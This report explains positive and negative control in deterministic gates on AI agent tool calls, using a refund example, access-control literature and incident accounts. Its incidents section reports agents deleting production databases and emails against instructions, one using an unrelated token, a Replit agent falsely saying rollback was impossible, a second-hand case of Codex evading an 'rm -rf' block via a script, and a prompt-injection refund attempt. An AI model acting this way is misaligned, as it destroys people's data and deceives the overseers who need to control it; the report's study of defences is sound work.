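# Positive and negative control in deterministic guardrails for AI agent actions

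## What are positive and negative control of an agent's actions?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by requesting actions that the surrounding software carries out. A customer-service agent, for example, might look up orders, issue refunds and close accounts. A guardrail is a check that limits what an agent can do, whatever the model has read or concluded. The two basic kinds are positive and negative control. Under positive control, the software runs an action only after confirming every condition that makes it permissible. Under negative control, it runs any action that doesn't match a list of forbidden cases. Computer scientists were already arguing for the permission-based design, positive control, by 1965.

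### From the model's text to the database

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a structured request, and other code runs the operation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement, with the code running on the application's side.

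An online shop might have an agent with a tool named issue_refund. A customer writes that a jacket arrived with a torn sleeve and asks for a refund.

1. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message, together with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In Claude's format, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, the call has an identifier, the tool's name and an input. Here the input is order 4417 and an amount of $60.
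3. The software reads the request and finds the function with that name.
4. The function tells the payment provider to return $60 and changes the order's database record from "paid" to "refunded".
5. The software passes the result back to the model, which writes the customer a confirmation.

Until the function runs, nothing outside the conversation has changed, and the software can still discard the request. Afterwards, the shop can only try to recover the money. A *gate* is a check that runs just before the function and either allows the tool call or blocks it. An instruction in the prompt ("never refund more than $100") works earlier and only makes some requests less likely. A filter on the agent's final message runs after the function, so it can't block the call.

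*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of coded gates for agents, writes a gate as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The gate needs the database state because the request alone may not show whether the action is correct. A request to refund $60 on order 4417 may be correct on Monday, but an identical request on Tuesday would be wrong if a colleague had paid the refund in between. When a gate in this study rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives a rejection message instead of the result, so it can try a different plan. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can also return the call with corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human.

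### Enabling conditions and prohibitions

An agent does little harm if it gets a delivery date wrong. A call to issue_refund is a *privileged action*, meaning a tool call that changes something valuable or hard to reverse, such as money, data or access rights. The shop could write its refund rules in either of two ways.

Under positive control, the refund runs only if the gate has validated all of these:

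- the order belongs to the customer who has logged in
- the payment for it has cleared
- this refund plus any earlier ones comes to no more than the customer paid
- the purchase is at most 30 days old

Under negative control, the refund runs unless one of these applies:

- the account carries a fraud flag
- the shop has already refunded the order in full
- the amount is above $500

Each item on the first list is an *enabling condition*, a fact that the gate must see shown to hold before the action may run. Each item on the second is a *prohibition*, a listed circumstance that blocks the action when it is shown to hold. With enabling conditions C₁ to Cₙ and prohibitions P₁ to Pₘ, the two designs are:

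- positive control: run if and only if every one of C₁, …, Cₙ is shown to hold
- negative control: run if and only if none of P₁, …, Pₘ is shown to hold

Most of the difference lies in the words "shown to hold". A prohibition on accounts with a fraud flag can easily be rewritten as a requirement that the account have no fraud flag. The two versions produce the same results when the records are complete and correct, but different results when a record is missing.

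"Shown" also implies that the evidence comes from a source other than the model. If issue_refund took an argument named customer_verified and the gate only checked whether its value was "true", the gate would be relying on a value the model had supplied. A real validation checks the login session or the payment record.

Rules can combine the two lists by requiring all four conditions and also refusing flagged accounts. That is still positive control, since a refund that violates no prohibition but fails a condition does not run. Either design can produce a *false block*, which stops a legitimate refund, or a *missed violation*, which lets a forbidden one through. Positive control, too, misses violations when its list of conditions is incomplete.

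Both terms have other meanings in nuclear command and experimental design. In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific*, Hayes (2021) defines negative controls as measures against any use of nuclear weapons by mistake, and positive controls as measures that keep the weapons always available for immediate use. The US Strategic Air Command, however, had a "positive control" system much closer to the sense used here, in which bombers returned to base unless their pilots received a "go" message (Burr, 2010). In experimental design, according to *The controls that got out of control*, a positive control is a treatment known to produce the expected outcome, and a negative control is a comparison that the tested variable should not affect.

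### Three separate choices

After the shop writes its refund rules, it still has to decide what happens to requests that no rule covers, what happens when the check breaks, and who does the checking.

Suppose a developer adds a tool named issue_store_credit and nobody writes a rule for it. The gate blocks calls to the new tool under *default deny* and lets them pass under *default allow*. A shop that uses default allow can hold issue_refund to four strict conditions and still let the agent issue store credit without any conditions, because its positive control covers only issue_refund and the default covers every other tool. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail system, rejects calls to unknown tools. *Reason Less, Verify More* uses default allow, so a call executes unchanged unless a gate rejects it.

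A check can also crash, time out or lack the data it needs. A gate *fails closed* if it then blocks the action and *fails open* if it lets the action proceed. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a product with two separate settings for each agent. The "mode" determines whether the policy's decisions take effect, and the "fail mode" determines what the software does when the policy server doesn't respond. By default, the software lets the call run and writes a marker to a local journal, so an agent that is under full enforcement while the server is up is under none when it goes down. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* also fail open, so that a bug in a gate doesn't create new false blocks.

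The third choice is whether code or a model makes the decision. Coded gates are normally *deterministic*, meaning they give the same decision every time for the same request, data and rules. The alternative is a *classifier*, a model that judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a coded design in which the agent's model picks an action from a finite list, a checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed action into a real tool call. The paper's theorem is that, if the checker is correct and every action has to pass through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that is off the list or that the checker denies. The guarantee covers only which actions run, so the model can still propose harmful ones, and a badly written rule will give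 the same wrong decision every time. A classifier can handle cases that are hard to put into code, but it decides by reading text, so different wording may change its decision.

It is tempting to equate code with positive control and models with negative control, but either kind of rule works with either kind of judge. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tests a model as judge with both. In one configuration the judge admits a turn of the conversation only if it matches a list of permitted intents, and in another it has only a list of disallowed ones. (The judge rules on turns of conversation rather than tool calls, but the logic carries over.)

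| Rule | Who decides | Published example | The same idea in the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Code | *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*: only listed actions that a coded checker authorises can run | Code confirms all four conditions against the shop's records |
| Negative | Code | *Reason Less, Verify More*: a call runs unless one of the coded gates rejects it | Code looks for a fraud flag, an earlier full refund or an amount above $500 |
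| Positive | Model | *Persona Guardrail* with an allowlist: a turn passes only if the judge matches it to a permitted intent | A model reads the conversation and passes only requests that fit the written refund policy |
| Negative | Model | *Persona Guardrail* with only a blocklist: the judge looks for disallowed intents | A model reads the conversation and stops requests that look like fraud |

In the literature, "fail-open" often covers both unlisted requests and broken checks. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional policy enforcer in Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, which asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the tool has no policy, the enforcer has the model judge the call against an empty one. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the enforcer returns "allow". The paper calls all of this "fail-open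 handling", which reasonably describes the result, since five of the six paths through the code let the call run. But a tool without a policy needs a policy or a default that blocks it, whereas an unreadable reply needs better error handling. Below, "default deny" and "default allow" refer only to requests that no rule mentions, and "fail closed" and "fail open" only to checks that break.

### Permission rather than exclusion

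The standard argument for positive control comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on how computers shared by many users should guard stored information. The second of the tutorial's eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Access is denied by default, and the protection scheme identifies the conditions under which it is permitted. In this report's terms, that is positive control combined with default deny. The tutorial credits the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. People who build agent gates still refer to the tutorial. For example, *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, cites it.

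In a large system, they write, some objects "will be inadequately considered", and it is safer if the forgotten ones are inaccessible. They also argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to result in a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that excludes tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

If a programmer types 3 days instead of 30 in the enabling condition of the refund rules, customers with week-old purchases will be refused refunds and will complain within hours. If the programmer misspells the name of the fraud flag in the prohibition, flagged accounts will get refunds and everything will look normal. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports a similar failure in Anthropic's coding agent, where a deny list whose contents are wholly invalid blocks nothing. It advises writing a control as an allowlist if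 the control has to hold even when its own value is mistyped.

Saltzer and Schroeder base this argument on experience, not measurements, and they present their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Their phrase "tends to" also allows for exceptions. For example, typing 300 days instead of 30 would loosen the positive rule, and no customer would complain.

Wrong refusals are also somewhat harder to detect quickly when an agent receives them. A person would usually complain, but an agent changes its plan and perhaps tells the customer that no refund is possible, so the false block looks like an ordinary answer. To get the quick detection Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, a shop would need to log refusals and have someone read them, or send repeated ones to a person, as *GuardianAgentBench* does.

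A second principle in the paper, "separation of privilege", supports requiring several enabling conditions. A lock that requires two keys is more robust than a lock that requires one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so a single accident or deception isn't enough to open it. For a large refund, the keys could be a payment record in one system and a manager's approval in another. If both facts came from a note the agent had written, they would count as only one key.

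### Every route to the action

A gate only works if the agent can't go around it. Saltzer and Schroeder call "complete mediation" the primary underpinning of the protection system. This principle requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They are also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. For example, a gate that checked the customer's identity only at the start of a chat would still approve a refund after the shop had suspended the account.

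Gaps of this kind are easy to create with current tools. OpenAI warns that its input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, its output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, and its tool guardrails only on the tools the developer has attached them to. If the shop's front-desk agent hands refunds to a specialist agent, a check on the front desk's input does not cover the specialist's call to issue_refund. OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, which in the shop's case is the function that moves the money.

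Even that does not cover an agent that can run general commands. With a command line and the right password, it can change the order's record without calling issue_refund. *LEANGUARD* stops calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, including general shell commands. On DTap, the one of its two benchmarks in which attackers try to misdirect the agent, these made up 13% of the calls it stopped. The generality that makes a command line hard to check also makes it useful, so this presumably blocks some legitimate work too.

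## What does each design do with a case nobody anticipated?

The choice between conditions and prohibitions starts to matter when a value is missing or when the rule writer didn't anticipate the request.

### When the two rules agree

Positive control runs an action if and only if the gate can show that all of the conditions C₁ to Cₙ are true, while negative control runs it unless the gate can show that at least one of the conditions P₁ to Pₘ is true.

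This example uses four conditions for the refund tool: the customer has logged in (C₁, identity), the order belongs to that customer (C₂, ownership), this refund and any earlier ones total no more than the customer paid (C₃, amount), and the order is at most 30 days old (C₄, age).

For a fair comparison, the negative design needs the mirror image of each condition, instead of the fraud flag and $500 limit used earlier. P₄, for example, becomes "the order is more than 30 days old", and in general each Pᵢ is ¬Cᵢ. By De Morgan's law, a basic rule of logic, denying an "or" statement amounts to denying each of its parts:

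¬(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ P₃ ∨ P₄) = ¬P₁ ∧ ¬P₂ ∧ ¬P₃ ∧ ¬P₄ = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ∧ C₄

The negative and positive designs use the same test to decide whether to run a refund, so negative control isn't inherently more lenient.

The derivation assumes that every condition has a matching prohibition and that the gate can determine whether each one is true. If the shop forgets P₄, the negative design will refund year-old orders while the positive one still refuses them. If it forgets C₄ instead, the results are reversed. An unknown value, however, always makes the positive design stricter and the negative design more lenient.

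### Unknown values

Suppose the shop imported order 4417 from an older system that didn't store dates. The gate can't check whether the order is at most 30 days old or older than that. Logicians handle such cases by adding a third truth value, "unknown", whose negation is also unknown.

| Order is at most 30 days old (C₄) | Order is more than 30 days old (P₄) | Positive control | Negative control |
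|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | allows | allows |
| false | true | blocks | blocks |
| unknown | unknown | blocks, because the gate can't show C₄ | allows, because the gate can't show P₄ |

When a rule has several conditions, the usual convention makes the whole "and" statement false if any part is false, true if every part is true, and unknown otherwise. If C stands for the whole statement, and the prohibitions are again mirror images, the two designs reduce to:

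- positive control: run if and only if C is true
- negative control: run if and only if C is not false

The two designs disagree only when C is unknown, meaning that no condition is known to fail and at least one lacks data. If a refund's date was missing but its amount was clearly too high, both designs would still block it.

*Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values* (2020) raises the question of whether to treat every unknown as false. This would be simpler, and it works for "the order is at most 30 days old", where false blocks the refund. It goes wrong when a rule contains the word "not". If a missing fraud flag counts as false, then "the account is not flagged" comes out true, and the gate treats a missing record as proof of good standing.

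*LEANGUARD* avoids this by keeping errors separate from false values. Its policies contain permits, which authorise a class of actions, requirements, which add conditions, and forbids, which are prohibitions. It admits a call if and only if:

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no part of the evaluation failed)

Because of the last term, a prohibition blocks the call when the data it needs is missing. In tests on DTap, this stopped 835 market orders for shares, because they came without a price and the gate couldn't determine their effect. Market orders are an ordinary way to trade, so a real broker would need another rule for them.

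A rule's wording doesn't always reveal how it treats unknowns. In the database system PostgreSQL, a developer can attach the check "price > 0" to a table of products. The database accepts a row if the expression is true or null (its term for a missing value), so a product without a price passes, even though the check looks like an enabling condition. The developer has to add a separate rule against nulls. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a tool for testing Java agents when developers build them, behaves similarly. If a policy restricts a parameter to certain values, the tool checks the value only when there is one, so the policy must separately require the parameter to be present.

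### Values that someone has hidden

Attackers sometimes cause data to go missing deliberately. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) gives the example of a document from an Austrian member that other Austrian members are forbidden to see. An Austrian attacker can open the document by corrupting her nationality record, because the gate can then no longer determine that the prohibition applies.

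This policy violates a definition of safety that the paper cites from Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, under which an incomplete request should succeed only if the complete request would have. Positive control meets the definition as long as the gate marks every missing value as unknown, because if all the conditions came out true despite the gaps, filling them in can't make any condition false. Negative control doesn't meet it, since the missing value might have triggered a prohibition.

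Marking missing values as unknown can be difficult, though. *PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011), which presents a language for access policies, describes a company whose staff may read its confidential files unless they also work for a direct competitor. The gate can refuse a request that names no employer, but if a user hides only the competitor, the request looks complete and the user appears not to work there.

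The refund rules have the same weakness in C₃, which adds up earlier refunds. If the record of an earlier $60 refund is missing, the total is $60 too low, and the gate finds the condition satisfied. The gate would need independent evidence that the record should exist, such as a count of refunds from the payment provider, to detect that it is missing.

### Four requests

The table below shows how each design handles four requests. By default, the positive design denies calls to tools without rules, and the negative design allows them.

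| Request | Identity | Ownership | Amount | Age | Positive control | Negative control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 on order 4417, bought 12 days ago | true | true | true | true | allows | allows |
| The same refund, but the order has no date | true | true | true | unknown | blocks | allows |
| Give $60 of store credit with a newly added tool | no rule | no rule | no rule | no rule | blocks | allows |
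| Refund $60 on order 4417, bought 12 days ago, to a payment account the customer has never used | true | true | true | true | allows | allows |

The refund without a date may well be legitimate. Positive control still blocks it, and someone has to find the date or approve the refund by hand. Negative control allows the refund, and would do the same if the order were five years old.

Store credit is more complicated than the table suggests. In logic, an "and" statement with no parts is true because no part can fail. A gate that applied the positive formula literally would therefore run every call to a tool with an empty list of conditions. Default deny prevents this by requiring at least one rule to permit the action. That requirement is an "or" statement, which is false when it has no parts, so a tool with no permits stays blocked.

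*LEANGUARD*'s formula includes this requirement as its first term. In *AgentTrustCI*, by contrast, an empty list of allowed tools imposes no restriction, although a list of forbidden tools still applies. A developer who emptied the list of allowed tools to block every tool would instead remove the restriction.

XACML, an access-policy language from the standards body OASIS, also offers both designs as standard options. In OASIS (2013), the "deny-unless-permit" method returns "Permit" if any rule in a policy permits the request, and "Deny" otherwise. The "permit-unless-deny" method returns "Deny" if any rule denies the request, and "Permit" otherwise. A rule can also return "NotApplicable", when it doesn't cover the request, or "Indeterminate", when an error prevented a decision. The first method treats both of these results as "Deny", and the second treats them as "Permit".

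Deny-unless-permit has the safer default, but a shop using it would still have to put all four refund conditions into a single rule. If it wrote a separate permit rule for each condition, any logged-in customer could get a refund on any order. A separate rule denying refunds to flagged accounts wouldn't work either, because a permit overrides a denial under this method.

### The condition nobody wrote

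The refund to an unfamiliar account gets through because neither list covers where the money goes. Positive control blocks unlisted actions and unknown values. Once an action is on the list, however, the gate checks only the conditions someone wrote for it, so omitting a condition does as much damage as omitting a prohibition.

An attacker can exploit an omission like this. In one of *LEANGUARD*'s examples, an agent handling an exchange reads an instruction planted in a tool's output and tries to put the price difference on the attacker's gift card. The gate blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the customer's account. If the policy had included neither requirement, the gate would have allowed the call, even if it had correctly checked the login and the order.

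*LEANGUARD*'s tests on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, also suggest how common omissions are. The gate checked every call, but a model acting as judge flagged 182 that it had admitted. For 69 of these, the coded policy had rules for the tool but none on the behaviour in question. An audit of some of the flagged episodes found that the code lacked, for example, a limit on the total mobile data a customer could add. The figure of 69 overstates the problem, since the judge makes mistakes and 23 of these calls concerned the order in which the agent handled the customer's requests, which the benchmark's written policy doesn't regulate.

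The shop can shrink the gap by describing a legitimate refund more narrowly. It could require that the receiving account not be on a list of known fraudulent accounts, but the money could still go to any new account. Requiring the money to return to the payment method used for the purchase rules out every other destination, including ones nobody has considered.

*LEANGUARD* takes this approach in its policies for DTap. Each grant specifies, among other things, who may perform which operation on which resource, the destination, the maximum amount and the period of validity. A call has to match the grant exactly, and the grant can't contain wildcards.

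Multics, an early time-sharing system, offered wildcards as a convenience (Saltzer, 1974, *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*). One wildcard entry could give every member of a project access to a file, including people who joined later and whom the file's owner had never considered. A broad permission like this works as default allow within its scope.

The shop could go further and remove the agent's choice of destination. If issue_refund accepts only an order number and an amount, and the function looks up the original payment method itself, the agent cannot name another account. For tools that need more arguments, a developer can have software list every argument that no condition examines. In the refund example, that list would have included the payment account.

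It wouldn't find a relevant fact that appears in neither the request nor the rules. Suppose the customer's bank has already reversed the original payment after a complaint. All four conditions still hold, so the shop sends the money to the right card and the customer is refunded twice. To prevent this, someone at the shop has to know that banks can reverse payments and add a condition that checks for it.

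So nobody can show that the gap is closed. To prove its list complete, the shop would need a second, complete list of everything that can make a refund wrong, which it would already have used if it had one. Tests can reveal a missing condition but can't show that none remains. *LEANGUARD* provides computer-checked proofs that its decisions follow from the formal policy, but acknowledges in its limitations section that the proofs don't catch errors or omissions made when people turned the written policy into code.

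AI researchers met the same difficulty decades ago when they tried to list everything a robot needs to act successfully. They called it the qualification problem. John McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, but however long the list becomes, someone can think of another requirement.

Even a complete set of authorisation rules does not prevent all harm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* points out that a user with permission to send emails can still send harmful ones.

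### The case for listing only what is forbidden

Some work is too varied for a list of permitted actions. An agent researching a market report might need any of millions of search queries, and most bad ones would waste only a few seconds, so it makes more sense to ban a handful of sites and allow the rest. Similarly, the main version of the guardrail in *Reason Less, Verify More* has only four gates, each encoding one policy rule, and the developer doesn't have to describe everything else the agent might legitimately do.

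A simple calculation shows when this is worth it. Suppose a fraction q of unanticipated requests are harmful, each harmful one costs H if it runs, and each legitimate one costs B if the gate blocks it. Blocking them all is cheaper when:

q × H > (1 − q) × B

Suppose 1% of unanticipated requests are harmful. If a harmful refund costs $500 and a wrongly blocked one costs $2 in staff time, allowing all unanticipated refunds costs an average of $5.00 per request, while blocking them all costs $1.98. If a harmful search costs $1 and a wrongly blocked one costs 50 cents, allowing all unanticipated searches costs an average of one cent per request, while blocking them all costs about 50 cents.

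Blocking unanticipated actions can prevent a lot of legitimate work. For its DTap tests, *LEANGUARD* let agents read the customer's own records and public data but gave them no permission to change anything. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Agents failed 1,918 tasks with the gate that they completed without it. In 1,802 of these, the gate first intervened to refuse a patient registration or a write for which nobody had issued authority or approval. Only 103 began with missing data, an effect that the gate couldn't determine or a similar failed check. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, success stayed at about 75%. Few companies would deploy an agent with so few permissions, but a company with an incomplete list of permitted actions would lose some legitimate work in the same way.

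Refusing an action can also be dangerous. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that the traditional default of denying access may no longer be sufficient for connected devices, cars and planes. If an agent supervised a chemical plant, for example, a gate that blocked an unlisted command to close a leaking valve could make an accident worse.

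Supporters of positive control can reply that attackers can raise q. An attacker who learns that unlisted requests pass will look for harmful ones, so a rate measured in normal use may be far too low. Small harms also add up. An agent that mistakenly issues 10,000 store credits of $5 each has given away $50,000.

They can also argue that varied work can be listed. The shop doesn't need an entry for each search query, because a single entry, "read any public web page", covers them all. The shop could still ban particular sites within that entry, combining a broad permission with a short list of prohibitions. A new tool that sends messages or spends money would remain blocked until someone added it to the list.

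Multics allowed a similar combination. An owner could let everyone on the Inventory project read and write a file except one member, Smith. Saltzer admits that this broke the system's principle of relying on permission, but the alternative, listing every other member, was "clumsy." If the owner mistyped Smith's name, Smith could get into the file, but people outside the project still couldn't.

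## What happened when agents could do whatever was not blocked?

In 2025 and 2026, several people published accounts of agents accidentally deleting their data. In each case the agent had working access to the data, and no gate blocked the deletion. The accounts are detailed enough to check which enabling conditions would have prevented the deletion.

Public incident reports can't show how often such accidents happen. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents. It found 188 incidents in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any attacker, and a separate breakdown lists 65 deletions of data, code or cloud resources. These figures don't give a rate, because the study had no count of the tasks that agents completed safely. The number of incidents rises sharply from December 2025, but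 this may only reflect wider use of coding agents. Halamish and Tokarev also suspect that companies keep many incidents quiet, while striking losses get attention. For example, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the final cut of a Swedish reality show had been lost.

Accident reports also cannot be used to compare positive with negative control, because a gate that stops a deletion rarely makes the news, whether the deletion would have been disastrous or legitimate.

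### Four deletions

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also worked for deletions. Using the token and the volume's ID, the agent erased the database and the backups stored in the same volume with a single request.

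The agent's written rules prohibited guessing, and also prohibited running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool that tracks versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, so a gate that enforced the git rule exactly as written would have let the deletion request through.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records and calendars. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev still described some of it as permanently lost, so even a careful count can repeat early reports. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details, some of which come from the agent's own explanation. But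 Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the stored token, the request and the deletion.

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, shortening the older parts to make room. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that her instruction got lost in the process. The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer and kill its processes. Windows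 Central doesn't say whether the emails were recovered.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using an agent on Replit, a platform for building and running apps. He had asked it to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and then told it to freeze the code. He had also told it to show him all proposed changes first (SFist, 2025). The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he tried and recovered his data, as Vanlightly recounts. Replit's guide, which The Stack quotes, had described a rollback that covered database changes.

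Alexey Grigorev's accident in February 2026 was more complicated. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses, and manages its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. He had left that file on his old laptop. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Terraform on his new laptop to set up another website, Terraform found no record of the existing system and began building a duplicate. Grigorev stopped the run. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he told the agent to leave production alone, delete only the new resources and show him the list first.

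Grigorev then copied over an archive containing the old state file, and didn't notice when the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev agreed, thinking the file listed only the duplicates. The command deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of coursework, as well as the servers, network and automatic backups. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that Amazon Web Services (AWS), his cloud provider, found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

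### Which checks would have blocked the deletions?

A gate could have checked four conditions before each deletion. The table gives the likely result of each check, assuming the agent couldn't bypass the gate.

| Enabling condition | PocketOS | Yue's inbox | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target is a test system | blocks | blocks | unclear, because there may have been no separate test database | blocks, if the gate reads the state file |
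| The credential covers only what the task needs | blocks | blocks | unclear | blocks, if the new website has its own cloud account |
| A recent backup exists | probably allows | unclear | allows | allows |
| A person has approved the action | blocks, unless Crane approves by mistake | blocks | blocks | allows |

The environment check is easy when the software already separates test and live systems. Railway lets customers separate them, so its servers could presumably have looked up which environment the PocketOS volume belonged to. A gate on the developer's computer would have had only the volume's ID and needed a list of staging volumes to compare it with. Grigorev's command didn't name any targets, so a gate would have had to read the state file and look for the production database. Replit introduced separate databases only after the accident, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit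 AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

Newer models still confuse test and production environments. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups restored only part of the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about the credential. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every token could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but acknowledges that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token could cover a whole account, a workspace or a project, and Abdelwahab says project tokens could also be limited to one environment. These limits restrict where a token works, but PocketOS needed to restrict what it could do. If the domains belonged to the live site, the token would have needed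 access to production and could still have deleted the production volume. Railway also had a login method with finer permissions, but designed it for third-party apps.

A narrow credential would have been enough for Yue. The agent only had to read her emails and make suggestions, so it didn't need permission to delete anything.

The backup check would have failed because it required only a recent backup, not one that would survive the deletion. AWS had backed up Grigorev's database at 2 a.m., about 21 hours before the deletion, so a gate requiring a backup less than a day old would have let the command run. The command deleted that backup along with the database. PocketOS had the same problem, since its recent backups were in the volume that the agent erased. In Lemkin's case the check would also have allowed the deletion, but the rollback worked.

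### Approval in code

Yue and Lemkin had both told their agents in text to wait for approval. A gate can instead record approvals outside the conversation, where compaction wouldn't affect them, and refuse any deletion that hasn't been approved. Lemkin's freeze could have worked similarly, as a switch that he set and the gate checked. Because the freeze existed only in the chat, code had nothing reliable to check.

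*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a gate like this in a home-made assistant. The gate holds every call to a tool that isn't marked read-only until the user approves the call in an app. The call that runs must match the approved one byte for byte, and the approval expires after ten minutes. Lambert argues that this sort of control would have stopped both the PocketOS deletion and Yue's.

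This is convincing for Yue. Lambert's app groups at most six calls into one approval request, so deleting more than 200 emails would have taken at least 34 approvals, and the first would probably have alerted her. It is less certain for PocketOS. Lambert's own server provides all of the assistant's tools, but Cursor's agent could also type commands. A gate on a named Railway tool would have missed the deletion request. A gate on the command line would have held it for approval, along with ordinary commands such as those that run tests. A developer who approves dozens of commands an hour may stop reading them, and the deletion command identified the volume only by its ID. Still, it contained the word "volumeDelete", and Crane hadn't asked for any deletion.

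An approval gate would not have helped Grigorev. He had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, but he saw the proposal to run "terraform destroy" and agreed to it, so he would have approved the command at the gate too.

A request that listed the planned deletions, including the production database, would probably have alarmed Grigorev and might have changed his mind. Earlier that evening, he had stopped Terraform because it planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. Code can generate a list of planned deletions, and Grigorev now reviews each plan and runs destructive commands himself.

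### Would anyone have written the rule?

The right condition is easy to think of after an accident, so a fairer test is whether someone had stated the rule or applied it elsewhere beforehand.

People had usually required approval before the agent acted. Yue, Lemkin and Grigorev all asked to see proposed changes first. Amazon's engineers normally needed a second person's approval for production changes, but those involved in two incidents with AI tools did not need it, according to the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. In one of them, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in disrupting a service that shows customers their cloud costs. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, denies that the second incident affected AWS, and says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

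PocketOS could plausibly have required a staging target too, because the agent's task was confined to staging. It was much less likely to have prohibited deleting volumes, because Crane didn't know that the token could delete them. Default deny would have blocked the deletion without anyone having to think of it, because a list of permitted actions for a staging task would have left it out. This would have worked only if the list also applied to requests typed on the command line.

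Of these rules, Grigorev was least likely to write the improved backup condition. He teaches Terraform but didn't know that deleting an AWS database could delete its automatic backups, so he would probably have written the version that let the command run.

Grigorev could have used a simpler rule that already existed. AWS and Terraform both offer deletion protection, which blocks the deletion of a database until someone switches it off. He enabled both afterwards, but acknowledges that an agent with enough access could first run a command to switch them off. He tells Rootly about a post in which a developer had blocked the deletion command "rm -rf", and the coding agent Codex wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead. The story is second-hand, but it explains why he thinks agents shouldn't have access to production at all. Even so, he kept both his projects in one AWS account,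 because separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person.

Railway's main fix was to give users 48 hours to undo deletions made through its API, the interface that programs use. Its dashboard already had this delay, but the API had deleted volumes immediately. The fix doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right condition. A delay like this would also have helped Grigorev, who approved the wrong command but noticed the missing database that evening.

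## How does a gate outside the model decide on a tool call?

In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced Policy, a gate that companies can put between their agents and tools without changing the agents' code. AgentCore is AWS's set of services for running agents. Its gateway receives an agent's tool calls, and Policy checks each call against the company's rules before the gateway passes it to the tool. Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language AWS created for specifying who may do what.

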